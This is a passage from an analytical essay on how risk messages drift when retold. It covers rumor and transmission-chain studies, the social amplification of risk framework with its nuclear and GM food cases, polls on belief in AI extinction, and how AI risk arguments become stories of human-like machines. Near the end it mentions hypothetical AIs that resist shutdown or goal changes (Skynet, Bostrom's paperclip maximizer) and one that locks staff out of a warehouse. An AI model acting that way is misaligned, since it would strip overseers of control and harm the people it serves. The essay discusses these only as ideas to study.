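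Bartlett's subjects tended to keep some conclusion when they retold arguments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether conclusions were still correct after retelling. The coffee result depends on a condition, as many AI risk arguments do, so a short version can state a clear conclusion that the source does not support.

When the researchers looked only at summaries based on the best version from the previous step, most kinds of facts, though not the conclusion, survived at least as well as in direct summaries. A clear press release may therefore help journalists report how a study was done, but it does not guarantee that they will report the finding correctly.

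Knowledge of the subject helped people who summarized the original abstracts, but it made no reliable difference to how many facts survived in the chains. An expert who receives a poor summary may not be able to tell what is missing. Among summaries of similar quality, those that kept more of the abstract's key phrases lost less information in later steps.

### Rumors in the field

Sociologists in the 1940s and 1950s found that rumors did not always become shorter and less accurate as they spread, the way Allport and Postman's picture descriptions had. Theodore Caplow collected rumors among American soldiers in the Pacific during the Second World War and reported in 1947 that the rumors' accuracy did not noticeably decline as they spread. Soldiers who lived and worked together could compare what they had heard and consider who had told them. They also had good reason to want accurate news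 about where they were going next.

In 1951 Warren Peterson and Noel Gist described rumors in an American town after the murder of a teenage babysitter. The stories grew as people speculated about who had done it and why, rather than shrinking to a few details. Unlike someone describing a picture in an experiment, people trying to make sense of a frightening event have a reason to add explanations.

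Neither study recorded every retelling, so they show less clearly than a chain experiment who changed what. False rumors may have died out among the soldiers because people stopped repeating them, even if individual retellings were no more accurate than in the laboratory. Still, the two studies give good reason not to treat Allport and Postman's 70 percent loss of detail as a general law of rumor.

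### Political news heard from another person

Carlson (2019), in *Through the Grapevine*, used real news articles to study what people learn about politics from one another. In her first experiment, three groups of 150 Americans took part in three-person chains about the candidates for the 2016 presidential election. The first people in the chains passed on only about 3 percent of the original article's 228 pieces of information. After that, the messages shortened only slightly, from an average of 53 words to 43.

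The first messages averaged about 66 distortions each, but plainly wrong statements were rare. Carlson's coders counted a distortion whenever a number disappeared or a specific statement became general, and they did not agree closely on the totals.

For her next experiment, Carlson asked 492 people to read a Reuters article about American economic growth in early 2017 and write what they would tell someone else about it. Their messages averaged 37 words. On average, about 14 percent of the information in them was negative about the economy, compared with 18 percent in the article.

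The writer's party also affected the tone. Soon after Donald Trump became president, Republicans passed on more positive information about the economy, while Democrats passed on more negative information. This fits the idea that people shift messages toward what they already believe when they retell them. It also suggests that the preference for bad news seen in many laboratory chains may weaken or disappear when people have a political reason to prefer good news.

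Carlson then gave about 1,000 other Americans either the Reuters article or one of the messages, and tested them on six facts before and after. On average, people who read a message learned less than people who read the article, but those whose message came from a better-informed member of their own party learned as much. Carlson found that the writer's knowledge mattered more than the shared party. But she defined "better-informed" by comparing the writer's score with the reader's. Readers who knew little at the start were more likely to get a better-informed writer and had more left to learn, which may account for part of the result.

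People who learned the same facts from different sources formed different opinions. Those who read the article became more pessimistic about the economy, while those who heard from a better-informed member of their own party did not change their view. Readers of messages by Republicans also had a better opinion of Trump afterward than readers of the article or of messages by Democrats. The slant that writers added to a neutral report therefore influenced their readers.

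In everyday life, people may miss the benefit of talking to someone who knows more. Carlson (2019) reports on a London School of Economics blog that her work with Jaime Settle suggests people feel uncomfortable discussing politics with people who know more than they do, and avoid it.

### What should carry over to talks, articles, posts and conversation

People who attend a talk hear the argument directly from the speaker, so it starts to drift only when they describe it to others. Carlson's participants left out nearly all of the article they had just read, and people recalling a talk days later will probably do no better. Most numbers and conditions are likely to disappear the first time someone retells the talk. Audience questions can correct misunderstandings, but only for the people in the room.

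An article can reach thousands of readers without anyone else rewording it, so the journalist's summary is often the step that matters most, and results from long chains are less relevant. A journalist who works from the original can make the same mistakes as the people who summarized medical abstracts directly. If the journalist works from a press release or another article, the medical experiment suggests that the conclusion is especially likely to be misreported.

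How far a post spreads depends more on what people choose to share than on what they can remember. In the urban-legend experiment, social information had an advantage only in retelling, so it may matter little for posts. The advantage of negative content is more likely to carry over, since Acerbi found it in both retelling and sharing. It would then affect which posts people see more than what any one post says.

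Conversation is the form of everyday communication most like a transmission chain. According to the Social Science Research Council's description of Carlson's later book, about one-third of Americans get their news mainly from what their peers tell them or share on social media. Messages should lose detail in conversation as they do in experiments, because the loss appears with many kinds of material and is large after a single retelling. They should also drift toward the teller's existing views, as the triclosan, vaccination and economic messages did. A steady rise in alarm over many retellings is much less certain, because it would require a long series of people who each reword the message, lean the same way and never check the source. The field studies suggest that people who care about a rumor often do more than repeat it.

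## Public alarm over nuclear power, genetic modification and nanotechnology

People who hear about a danger may stop buying a product, join a protest or demand new rules, and these reactions can become news themselves. A transmission chain does not record them, but the social amplification of risk framework, which the triclosan experiments set out to test, is meant to cover the whole process. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed the framework to explain why hazards that technical experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern and economic damage, and why serious hazards, such as smoking and indoor radon, sometimes attract little interest.

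### From an event to its wider effects

The process usually begins with an event, such as an accident or the discovery of pollution. Most people learn about it indirectly, from what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations. These include scientists, regulators, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and networks of friends. A station selects some of the information it receives, interprets it and passes on its own version, which may make the danger seem greater or smaller.

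According to the framework, concern tends to rise when coverage is heavy or dramatic, when experts disagree in public, and when the subject evokes strong images, such as mushroom clouds. Heavy coverage may raise concern even if it is balanced, because frightening people is easier than reassuring them.

The public's response also depends on what the event seems to reveal, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck that kills many people may cause no lasting alarm, since most people think they understand trains. A small nuclear reactor accident may cause far more alarm if people take it to mean that nobody fully understands or controls reactors. Even reassurance can have a high signal value. If regulators say that a chemical in the water is less dangerous than other everyday risks, people may conclude that the regulators don't care about them.

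The last stage consists of secondary effects, such as lost sales, stricter regulation and distrust of related technologies. In the 1980s, for example, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25 percent, regardless of who had made it. People may also react to these secondary effects, which can start the process again.

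A station does much more than a link in a transmission chain.

| | Link in a chain | Amplification station |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what it is | One person or language model | A person, group or organization |
| What it receives | One version of one message | Many signals from different sources |
| Who receives its version | Usually the next link | Anyone from one friend to a whole country |
| Can it stay silent? | No | Yes |
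| What else can it do? | Nothing | Investigate, campaign, change rules or withdraw a product |

A station can also influence the original message. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater because the public was worried about them. It knew that leaded gasoline was also exposing people to the chemical through the air, but its first messages to the public left this out. Public concern therefore helped determine the original message, whereas in an experiment the seed is fixed before anyone reacts to it.

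### Nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. One dramatic report warned that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that the radiation released was unlikely to kill anyone, but that few accidents in American history had had such damaging effects on society. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power.

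The response may even have made reactors more dangerous, because operators around the world began shutting down and restarting their plants more often for safety checks, and these are the riskiest phases of operation. Kasperson and colleagues did not estimate whether the checks prevented more harm than they caused.

The framework was designed with Three Mile Island in mind, so the accident illustrates it well but is a poor test of it. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors, happened more than 20 years after the framework was designed. Bearth and Siegrist (2021) used Fukushima as a case study in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, exploring whether the disaster made people doubt that nuclear operators were competent and whether those doubts contributed to Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power.

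This fits the idea that an event's effects can spread far from where it happened, but other countries received the same news and kept their reactors. The framework allows for such differences because it includes political groups and cultural values, but it gives no way to predict which countries will react most strongly. Fukushima was also a severe accident, so a strong reaction to it does not by itself show that people exaggerated a small risk.

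### Genetically modified food in Britain

The British controversy over genetically modified (GM) food provides better evidence because researchers measured people's attitudes before, during and after it. Durant and Lindsey (2000) reconstructed the news coverage in *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a report for Parliament's science office. Until 1996 coverage of biotechnology was fairly positive, and shoppers bought cheese and tomato paste made with GM technology with little fuss. That year the government announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. The announcement damaged confidence in food regulation. North American soya and maize also began arriving with GM and conventional crops mixed, which made labeling difficult.

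In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed the immune systems of rats. He had not yet published the work, and his institute suspended him. Coverage peaked six months later. On February 12, 1999, *The Guardian* published a letter from about 20 scientists supporting him, and GM food was the main story in the national press and on television for the next eight to ten days.

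By then GM food was no longer mainly a science story. The leader of the opposition was calling for a moratorium, and two newspapers had launched campaigns. Political journalists wrote between 32 and 45 percent of the news articles in each phase of the controversy. Science and technology journalists wrote at most 15 percent in any phase, and none of the sampled news articles on the two days when the story broke. In January, a quarter of the articles about GM food also mentioned BSE or related subjects.

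Newspapers reported the same developments differently. On the same day, *The Guardian* had the headline "Gene crops could spell extinction for birds" and *The Times* had "Wildlife risks to be investigated". Durant and Lindsey found that the main division was between newspapers campaigning against GM food and those that weren't, not between tabloids and more serious papers. A campaigning newspaper has already decided what it wants readers to do. An experimenter who treated these newspapers as links in a transmission chain might overlook this and attribute their differences to memory or prior beliefs.

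In *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods*, Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002) found that people thought GM food riskier when coverage of its risks increased, and less risky again when coverage declined. Their opinion of its benefits fell and did not recover. Trust in the institutions responsible for protecting the public did not change.

Frewer and colleagues described the loss of perceived benefits as apparently permanent. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, it lasted for at least a year after the first reports, which does not prove it was permanent. Frewer's study also had no comparison group, because the whole country was exposed to the controversy. Newspapers, politicians and supermarkets were all reacting to one another, so the timing cannot show how much of the rise in concern the coverage caused. HSE's *Social amplification of risk* (2001),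 a report for Britain's workplace safety regulator on risk news in the same months, found that people also drew on personal experience and other sources.

In the influence equation from the triclosan study, a person's concern changes only when a new message arrives, so it would stay high after the coverage stopped. The decline in perceived risk therefore requires another explanation, such as reassuring messages, forgetting, or months of eating the food without noticing any harm.

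Later surveys also suggest that worry faded. FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003) reports that the share of British consumers concerned about GM food fell from 43 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2002. Concern about BSE fell even more, from 61 to 45 percent, so people may have become less worried about food in general.

However, the technology did not regain its earlier position. Food companies largely stopped using GM ingredients, the government tightened regulation, and by late 1999 public opinion had moved from cautious approval to skeptical disapproval. People who no longer consider a product very dangerous may still reject it if they think it offers them nothing, and a study that measured only perceived danger would have missed that rejection.

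### Nanotechnology and twenty years of American risk news

In the 2000s many people expected nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter, to provoke the next such controversy, but it never became a comparable national issue. One explanation consistent with the framework is that no event with high signal value brought it to the public's attention.

*Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this from the American press. Most earlier studies had searched for news about a single danger, which makes it hard to tell whether that danger received unusual attention. Bryce and colleagues instead collected 271,854 articles about risk of any kind, published by 17 national news outlets between January 2000 and July 2021. Each article had to contain the word "risk" and at least one related word, such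 as "hazard" or "safety". A computer model sorted the articles into 32 topics, which the researchers combined into seven categories.

They then searched each category for days with unusually heavy coverage, after adjusting for seasons and long-term trends. They called an event a signal event if it accounted for at least two such days within 30 days, with at least 15 articles about it on each day. They found 14, including the Columbia space shuttle disaster, the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx, Hurricane Katrina, Fukushima and several stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage lasted 40 days on average, ranging from two to 169.

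None of the 14 signal events concerned nanotechnology. The only one in the technology category was the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and later technology coverage was spread across subjects such as cybersecurity and data breaches. The American press therefore probably had no burst of alarm about nanotechnology comparable to the British coverage of GM food. The method was designed to find sudden peaks, so it could still have missed worrying articles that appeared steadily in small numbers.

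Nanotechnology coverage may have had no peak because nothing alarming happened, or because something did and newspapers saw no reason to pursue it. Article counts can't distinguish the two, and Bryce and colleagues did not measure what the public thought. Durant and Lindsey argue that coverage grows quickly when a story resonates with concerns people already have. When GM food became a story, people remembered BSE, political parties were in dispute and newspapers were running campaigns. Without similar conditions, a worrying experiment on nanotechnology might have received little attention.

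The number of articles is also a poor measure of how much danger they convey. One of the 14 signal events was the launch of COVID-19 vaccines, and the coverage Bryce and colleagues quote includes a statement that the benefits "far outweigh the risks". More articles like that could reassure readers. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* mentions a similar argument about social media, that a message can spread further without a matching rise in amplification.

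One danger can push others out of the news. When COVID-19 arrived, the outlets studied paid less attention to the opioid crisis and women's health. A danger may therefore appear to fade because editors have a bigger story, even if nobody has reassured the public or reduced the danger. Researchers who follow only one topic would struggle to notice this.

### Amplified compared with what?

Steve Rayner and Arie Rip objected that the amplification framework treats experts' estimate of a risk as correct and the public's view as a distortion. The James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research center, frames the problem as whether amplification makes a risk "louder or riskier".

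In their original paper, Kasperson and colleagues explicitly denied that there is a "true" risk and a "distorted" one. They thought that technical assessments were often too narrow, because counting deaths and injuries leaves out damage to institutions and communities. On this view, the strong reaction to Three Mile Island partly corrected the technical assessment. But in the same paper they set out to explain why risks that experts judged "relatively minor" cause strong concern. Kasperson (2012) still introduced the problem this way in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, so the experts' estimate remained partly central despite the denial.

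The objection is stronger against some claims than others. To show that concern rose during a controversy, researchers need only an earlier measurement, which Frewer and colleagues had. A transmission chain can show that a message became more alarming than the seed, whether or not the seed was accurate. But to show that the public overreacted, researchers need a reliable estimate of the danger. They have one for the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which is false. When experts disagree about a new technology, there may be no estimate good enough to show that anyone is overreacting.

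A risk can also get more attention and become more dangerous at the same time. If a false rumor leads people to refuse a vaccine, they and the people around them become more likely to catch the disease.

Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) reviewed the criticism and later research in *The social amplification of risk framework*. They point to a proposal by Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett to study how each group interprets the others' responses, instead of asking whose estimate is right. This avoids privileging experts, but it doesn't address whether the public's concern is justified, which is the question a government most needs to answer.

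### Explaining either outcome

Critics also say that the framework can explain any result after the fact. In the original paper, personal experience can make people more or less worried, and friends can amplify a risk or attenuate it. Declining coverage can explain why concern about GM food fell, but if concern had stayed high, stigma attached to the food could have explained that too. Cultural attraction theory has the same problem.

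Kasperson and colleagues reply in their 2022 review that the framework "is a conceptual framework and not a theory". They say it helps researchers organize evidence and find hypotheses to test, and doesn't need to predict outcomes to be useful. This defense is reasonable, but if the framework makes no predictions, successful case studies can't confirm it either, and its popularity shows only that researchers find it convenient.

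Some parts of the framework do lead to testable claims. One is that a large volume of coverage raises concern even when the coverage is balanced. An experimenter could test this by giving people either two or 20 balanced articles about an unfamiliar chemical. If the people who read 20 were no more worried than those who read two, that would be evidence against the claim, though not necessarily against the rest of the framework.

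The 2022 review also contains two small examples of research changing when retold. It presents the triclosan chains as an explanation of how social media distorts risk, although the participants talked face to face. It also says that Popovic and colleagues asked people to share information about "a hypothetical risk" and that stressed people attenuated the risk "via social media", but the chemical was real and the study did not involve social media. Both changes fit the review's interest in social media, as assimilation would predict, but two sentences are too few to rule out carelessness.

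### Who benefits from alarm or calm

Another objection is that words such as "signal" and "station" make the process sound like a fault in a radio, when some of the people involved are trying to change the outcome. Companies may want the public to stay calm about a product, while campaigners or competitors may want people to worry about it. During the GM controversy, for example, interest in organic food grew considerably, and newspapers questioned the science minister's links to biotechnology.

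The American opioid crisis is a more serious case. According to the 2022 review, Cantor and colleagues found that the framework helped them understand why the public reacted so little before 2011, while the crisis was growing. But they found that it gave too little weight to economic incentives, which they thought economic theory could explain better. They also could not use it to judge whether society's response had been appropriate.

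Kasperson and colleagues largely accept that these gaps exist. They say that researchers have rarely used the framework to study government officials, and that social media companies can profit from posts that provoke outrage. They also cite Ram and Webler, who used the framework to study the strategies of rival groups in offshore wind power. The framework can therefore accommodate deliberate persuasion, though researchers have to look for it. Ram and Webler add that groups can amplify a technology's benefits as well as its risks, a possibility that most studies of social amplification have ignored.

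### What the record helps predict about a new technology

After an alarming event, heavy coverage will probably fade within weeks or months, and concern may fade with it. The American data range from two to 169 days, which is too wide to usefully predict how long this will take. People's opinion of the technology's benefits may take longer to return to its earlier level than their sense of its danger, but the evidence comes from one technology in one country.

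Past failures in other fields can help predict objections to a new technology. British newspapers connected GM food with BSE, although the two had little in common scientifically. More recently, Cox and colleagues analyzed British workshops about technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants distrusted assurances that these were safe because they remembered similar assurances about fracking, which extracts gas by fracturing rock. Before introducing a new technology, researchers could therefore ask people which past failures it reminds them of. The answers would help identify likely objections, but not how many people will raise them.

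The record is much less useful for predicting which event will cause alarm. Pusztai's claims aired on television in August 1998, but the most intense coverage came the following February, after the political parties began arguing about GM food. No one could have predicted that delay from the content of his claims alone.

Famous controversies also make alarm look more likely than it is, because researchers seldom write histories of technologies that nobody worried about. To find out how often alarm occurs, they would have to list new technologies as they appear and follow all of them.

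## What audiences already believe about AI danger

The convergence models predict that retold messages drift toward what the tellers already believe. If they are right, the same AI risk argument could become more alarming in one group and less alarming in another, and predicting the direction requires knowing what each group believed beforehand. Recent surveys give some idea, but many measure general unease about AI rather than belief that it will cause extinction.

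### General concern and belief in extinction

General concern about AI is common in the United States and has been steady for three years. In a June 2026 survey, 52 percent of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 9 percent were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who were more concerned rose from 38 to 52 percent between December 2022 and August 2023 and has since stayed within two points of 52 percent.

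People can worry about AI without thinking about extinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July. Sixty-nine percent expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and 58 percent expected it to harm employment. The researchers did not ask about extinction.

Pollsters who do ask have had very different results. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey for Yahoo News. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll by the magazine The Argument, and *Poll* (Blaze Media, 2026) covers one that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports on concern instead of likelihood.

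| Poll | Sample and date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | 1,770 US adults, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 3,008 registered US voters, May 29–June 3, 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 2,064 US adults, September 13–15, 2026 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
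| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published September 30, 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Quinnipiac's 73 percent is probably the highest figure because people can be concerned about an outcome they think unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent might well be "somewhat concerned". The gap between 53 and 27 percent is harder to explain, since both questions were about likelihood. General concern hardly changed between the two polls, so differences in wording, answer options or sampling more likely explain the gap than a change in opinion.

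These percentages cannot be used directly as priors in the influence equation. A result of 53 percent means that about half of the respondents called the outcome likely, not that the average respondent gave it a 53 percent chance.

The two September polls also followed a burst of news about Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Hubinger's estimate. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. About 69 percent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Thirty-nine percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August, a rise small enough to be chance. General opinion seems to have changed little, but the polls don't show whether belief in extinction rose, because they don't compare answers to the same extinction question before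 and after the news.

Many people who believe in the danger may rarely mention it. Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely but did not list AI. The people who retell AI risk arguments could therefore hold quite different prior beliefs from the general public.

### Which danger people have in mind

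People can worry about AI and still doubt the particular argument they hear. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents had to pick one, so those in the majority may also worry about autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

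The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) concludes that Americans see generative AI as having limited agency. Part of its evidence is that only 29 percent thought such systems could operate in the public's best interest. But someone who fears that AI will pursue the wrong goals would also disagree with that statement, so the result is weak evidence of how much independence people think AI has.

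If people find misuse easier to imagine, they may turn an argument about losing control of AI into one about criminals or governments using it. The retold version could be just as frightening but call for quite different precautions. Language models might change warnings in the opposite direction. When Kauk asked 241 of them for the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, almost all chose loss of control, so a model summarizing a vague warning might add that cause where a person would add misuse.

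### Researchers and other groups

AI researchers disagree about how likely AI doom is. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the median estimate in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey was 10 percent, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 1 and 25 percent. A warning of a 10 percent chance would therefore seem at least ten times too high to a quarter of the respondents and less than half as high as it should be to another quarter.

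*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about safety may make experts more worried, or worried experts may read more about it, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Estimates for lesser disasters are easy to confuse with estimates for extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Someone who remembers only "experts", "10 percent" and "catastrophe" could easily confuse this finding with the AI Impacts result.

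Public opinion of AI seems to vary more with experience of using it than with party. In the Annenberg survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. By party, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected this. In the Politico poll, as reported by Blaze Media, 17 percent on both the left and the right said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

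### Experiments with warnings about extinction

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were American, except for 1,500 in Britain. Some read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks from AI, some read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and some read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

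The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range, so a few headlines left people's earlier opinions mostly in place. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and was not reliable once the researchers corrected for running many tests. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so some may have become more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe but not that it will.

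Reading catastrophic headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points out of ten lower than the control group did, a result just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants in every group still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

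This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals care less about present harms, at least in the short term. The finding may not extend to institutions, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, but a newspaper has limited space and a regulator has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

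A longer and more personal warning may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event in March 2026 at which Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with a moderator and took questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. It rose by 12 points among those who said they had heard a little about the arguments before the event and by 3 among those who said they had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

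The attendees had chosen to go to a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before it began they were already far more worried than most AI researchers. The survey had no comparison group, and Soares and the moderator ran it themselves. They asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so people who were impressed by the talk may have understated how much they knew beforehand.

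The influence equation implies that an alarming message should move people further if their initial estimates are lower. At Harvard, initial estimates did not significantly predict whose estimates changed. This is weak evidence against the equation, because the sample was small and each answer option covered up to 20 percentage points, but it suggests that familiarity may matter as well as the initial estimate.

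Believing that AI could cause human extinction may also do little to make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when messages describe threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Their conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's study, where participants gave higher ratings to immediate harms. However, some members of Trippenbach and Scala's team work in advocacy and communications, and may already have had views about which messages succeed.

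### Which way AI risk arguments should drift

The convergence model predicts that a strong argument should weaken when retold among people who find an AI catastrophe implausible, and that a hedged argument should become stronger when retold among worried people. A general bias toward negative content would instead make the final version more alarming in both groups.

The table shows how these influences could combine. It uses invented priors of 0.10 for doubtful listeners and 0.70 for worried ones, on a scale from no danger to certain catastrophe. The influence factor of 0.45 is a published value, and the negative tilt of 0.15 is close to the rough estimates for nuclear energy and food additives.

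| Listeners | Danger in the original argument | End point without a negativity bias | End point with a negativity bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | Strong (0.80) | 0.10, weaker | 0.37, weaker |
| Doubtful | Hedged (0.30) | 0.10, weaker | 0.37, stronger |
| Worried | Strong (0.80) | 0.70, weaker | 0.97, stronger |
| Worried | Hedged (0.30) | 0.70, stronger | 0.97, stronger |

With these numbers, doubtful people would make the strong argument more alarming than the original only if the tilt exceeded 0.385. A negativity bias of the size estimated from earlier chains would therefore slow the weakening but not reverse it.

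These predictions come from experiments on other topics, and no published transmission chain appears to have begun with an AI risk argument. Messages in the flu-vaccination chains did not become steadily more extreme, so if people with firm views on AI behave the same way, most of the change may come in the first retelling.

### Why communities could end with different versions

In the model, two communities that hear the same argument end up with versions that are as far apart as their prior beliefs were. If both communities have an equally strong negativity bias, their versions shift in the same direction but don't get closer together.

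Moussaïd and colleagues found a stronger effect in simulations where each teller slightly altered the balance of positive and negative statements according to their own level of concern. After 50 retellings, messages had usually become strongly positive or strongly negative, often more extreme than the group's original opinion. Communities that began slightly on opposite sides of neutral could therefore end up with opposite versions. Even a neutral message in a neutral group sometimes became extreme as random changes accumulated, so a community's initial opinion would not always predict the result.

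People with different views can emphasize different parts of the same source, as they did with Hoes and Gilardi's findings. In a post announcing the paper, Hoes wrote that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to that phrase and, citing the paper, says the claim that extinction warnings distract people "simply is not true". Neither summary includes the mixed results on immediate harms. Both writers had access to the paper, so they chose what to emphasize rather than forgetting the rest.

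Skeptics may also exaggerate a claim they want to reject. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's ten-year estimate, then restates it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". The shorter period makes the claim more alarming, even though she argues that readers shouldn't trust such numbers. Skepticism may not have caused the mistake, since the Los Angeles Times summary shortened the period similarly. But the prediction that skeptics will weaken an argument applies most clearly to what they assert themselves. They may preserve or exaggerate a claim they attribute to someone else, and a later listener could remember the claim but forget that the teller rejected it.

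## Stories of malevolent and awakening machines

A retelling can change why a machine is supposed to be dangerous, as well as how dangerous it sounds. Suppose a company trains an AI to keep a warehouse floor clean, and the AI locks the staff out because people bring in dirt. Someone who half remembers this might say that an AI got sick of the staff and threw them out, which keeps the event but replaces the cleaning goal with a grudge.

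According to the machine-agency attractor hypothesis, AI risk arguments tend to turn into stories about machines with human motives as people retell them. Such a machine would be an attractor, in the sense of cultural attraction theory, because hatred, revolt and awakening are easier to grasp than a badly specified goal. This change could lead people to expect a dangerous AI to be hostile, and so to trust one that is polite.

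Carlsmith's argument already concerns systems that make plans and seek power because power is useful to them, so a retelling in which an AI "wants" something has not necessarily drifted. The hypothesis predicts that tellers will go further and add a human motive such as resentment, or say that the machine has become conscious. Either addition can occur without the other, since a machine could be conscious and friendly, or do enormous damage without being conscious.

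### Why tellers might add human motives

People readily think of motives even when watching things that have no minds. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people. But Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to suggest a story, and a person can call a triangle angry without believing that it is. Since social stories have an advantage in retelling, a story about an AI that behaves like a character could survive better than one about an AI that behaves like a faulty thermostat.

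In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", robots revolt and kill almost everyone. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware and attacks humanity when its operators try to switch it off. Someone who has forgotten why an AI might be dangerous could fill the gap with a plot like these, much as Bartlett's subjects replaced a Kathlamet description of a death with an English one. This is plausible, but none of the chain experiments described so far tested it.

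The third proposed cause is mild counterintuitiveness. Boyer, who also worked on the threat experiments, proposed that ideas spread well if they break one or two ordinary expectations and respect the rest, like a statue that hears prayers. A computer that wakes up and resents its owner would qualify. In 2001 Justin Barrett and Melanie Nyhof found that counterintuitive items survived better than ordinary ones in short transmission chains. This effect seems weaker than that of negative emotional content, and it doesn't clearly favor stories that give machines human motives, since a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips is at least as strange as a resentful one.

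### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known story about AI risk comes from Bostrom (2003). *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* imagines a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom used the example to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and warned that anthropomorphizing superintelligence leads to misconceptions. His machine resists anyone who tries to change its goal, so a retelling in which it fights people is faithful to the original, but one in which it hates them adds a motive that Bostrom did not give it.

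Some later writers kept this point. In a summary of the argument published by Econlib (2016), an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson questioned whether "psychopath" was the right word for a paperclip maximizer, because human norms had never applied to it.

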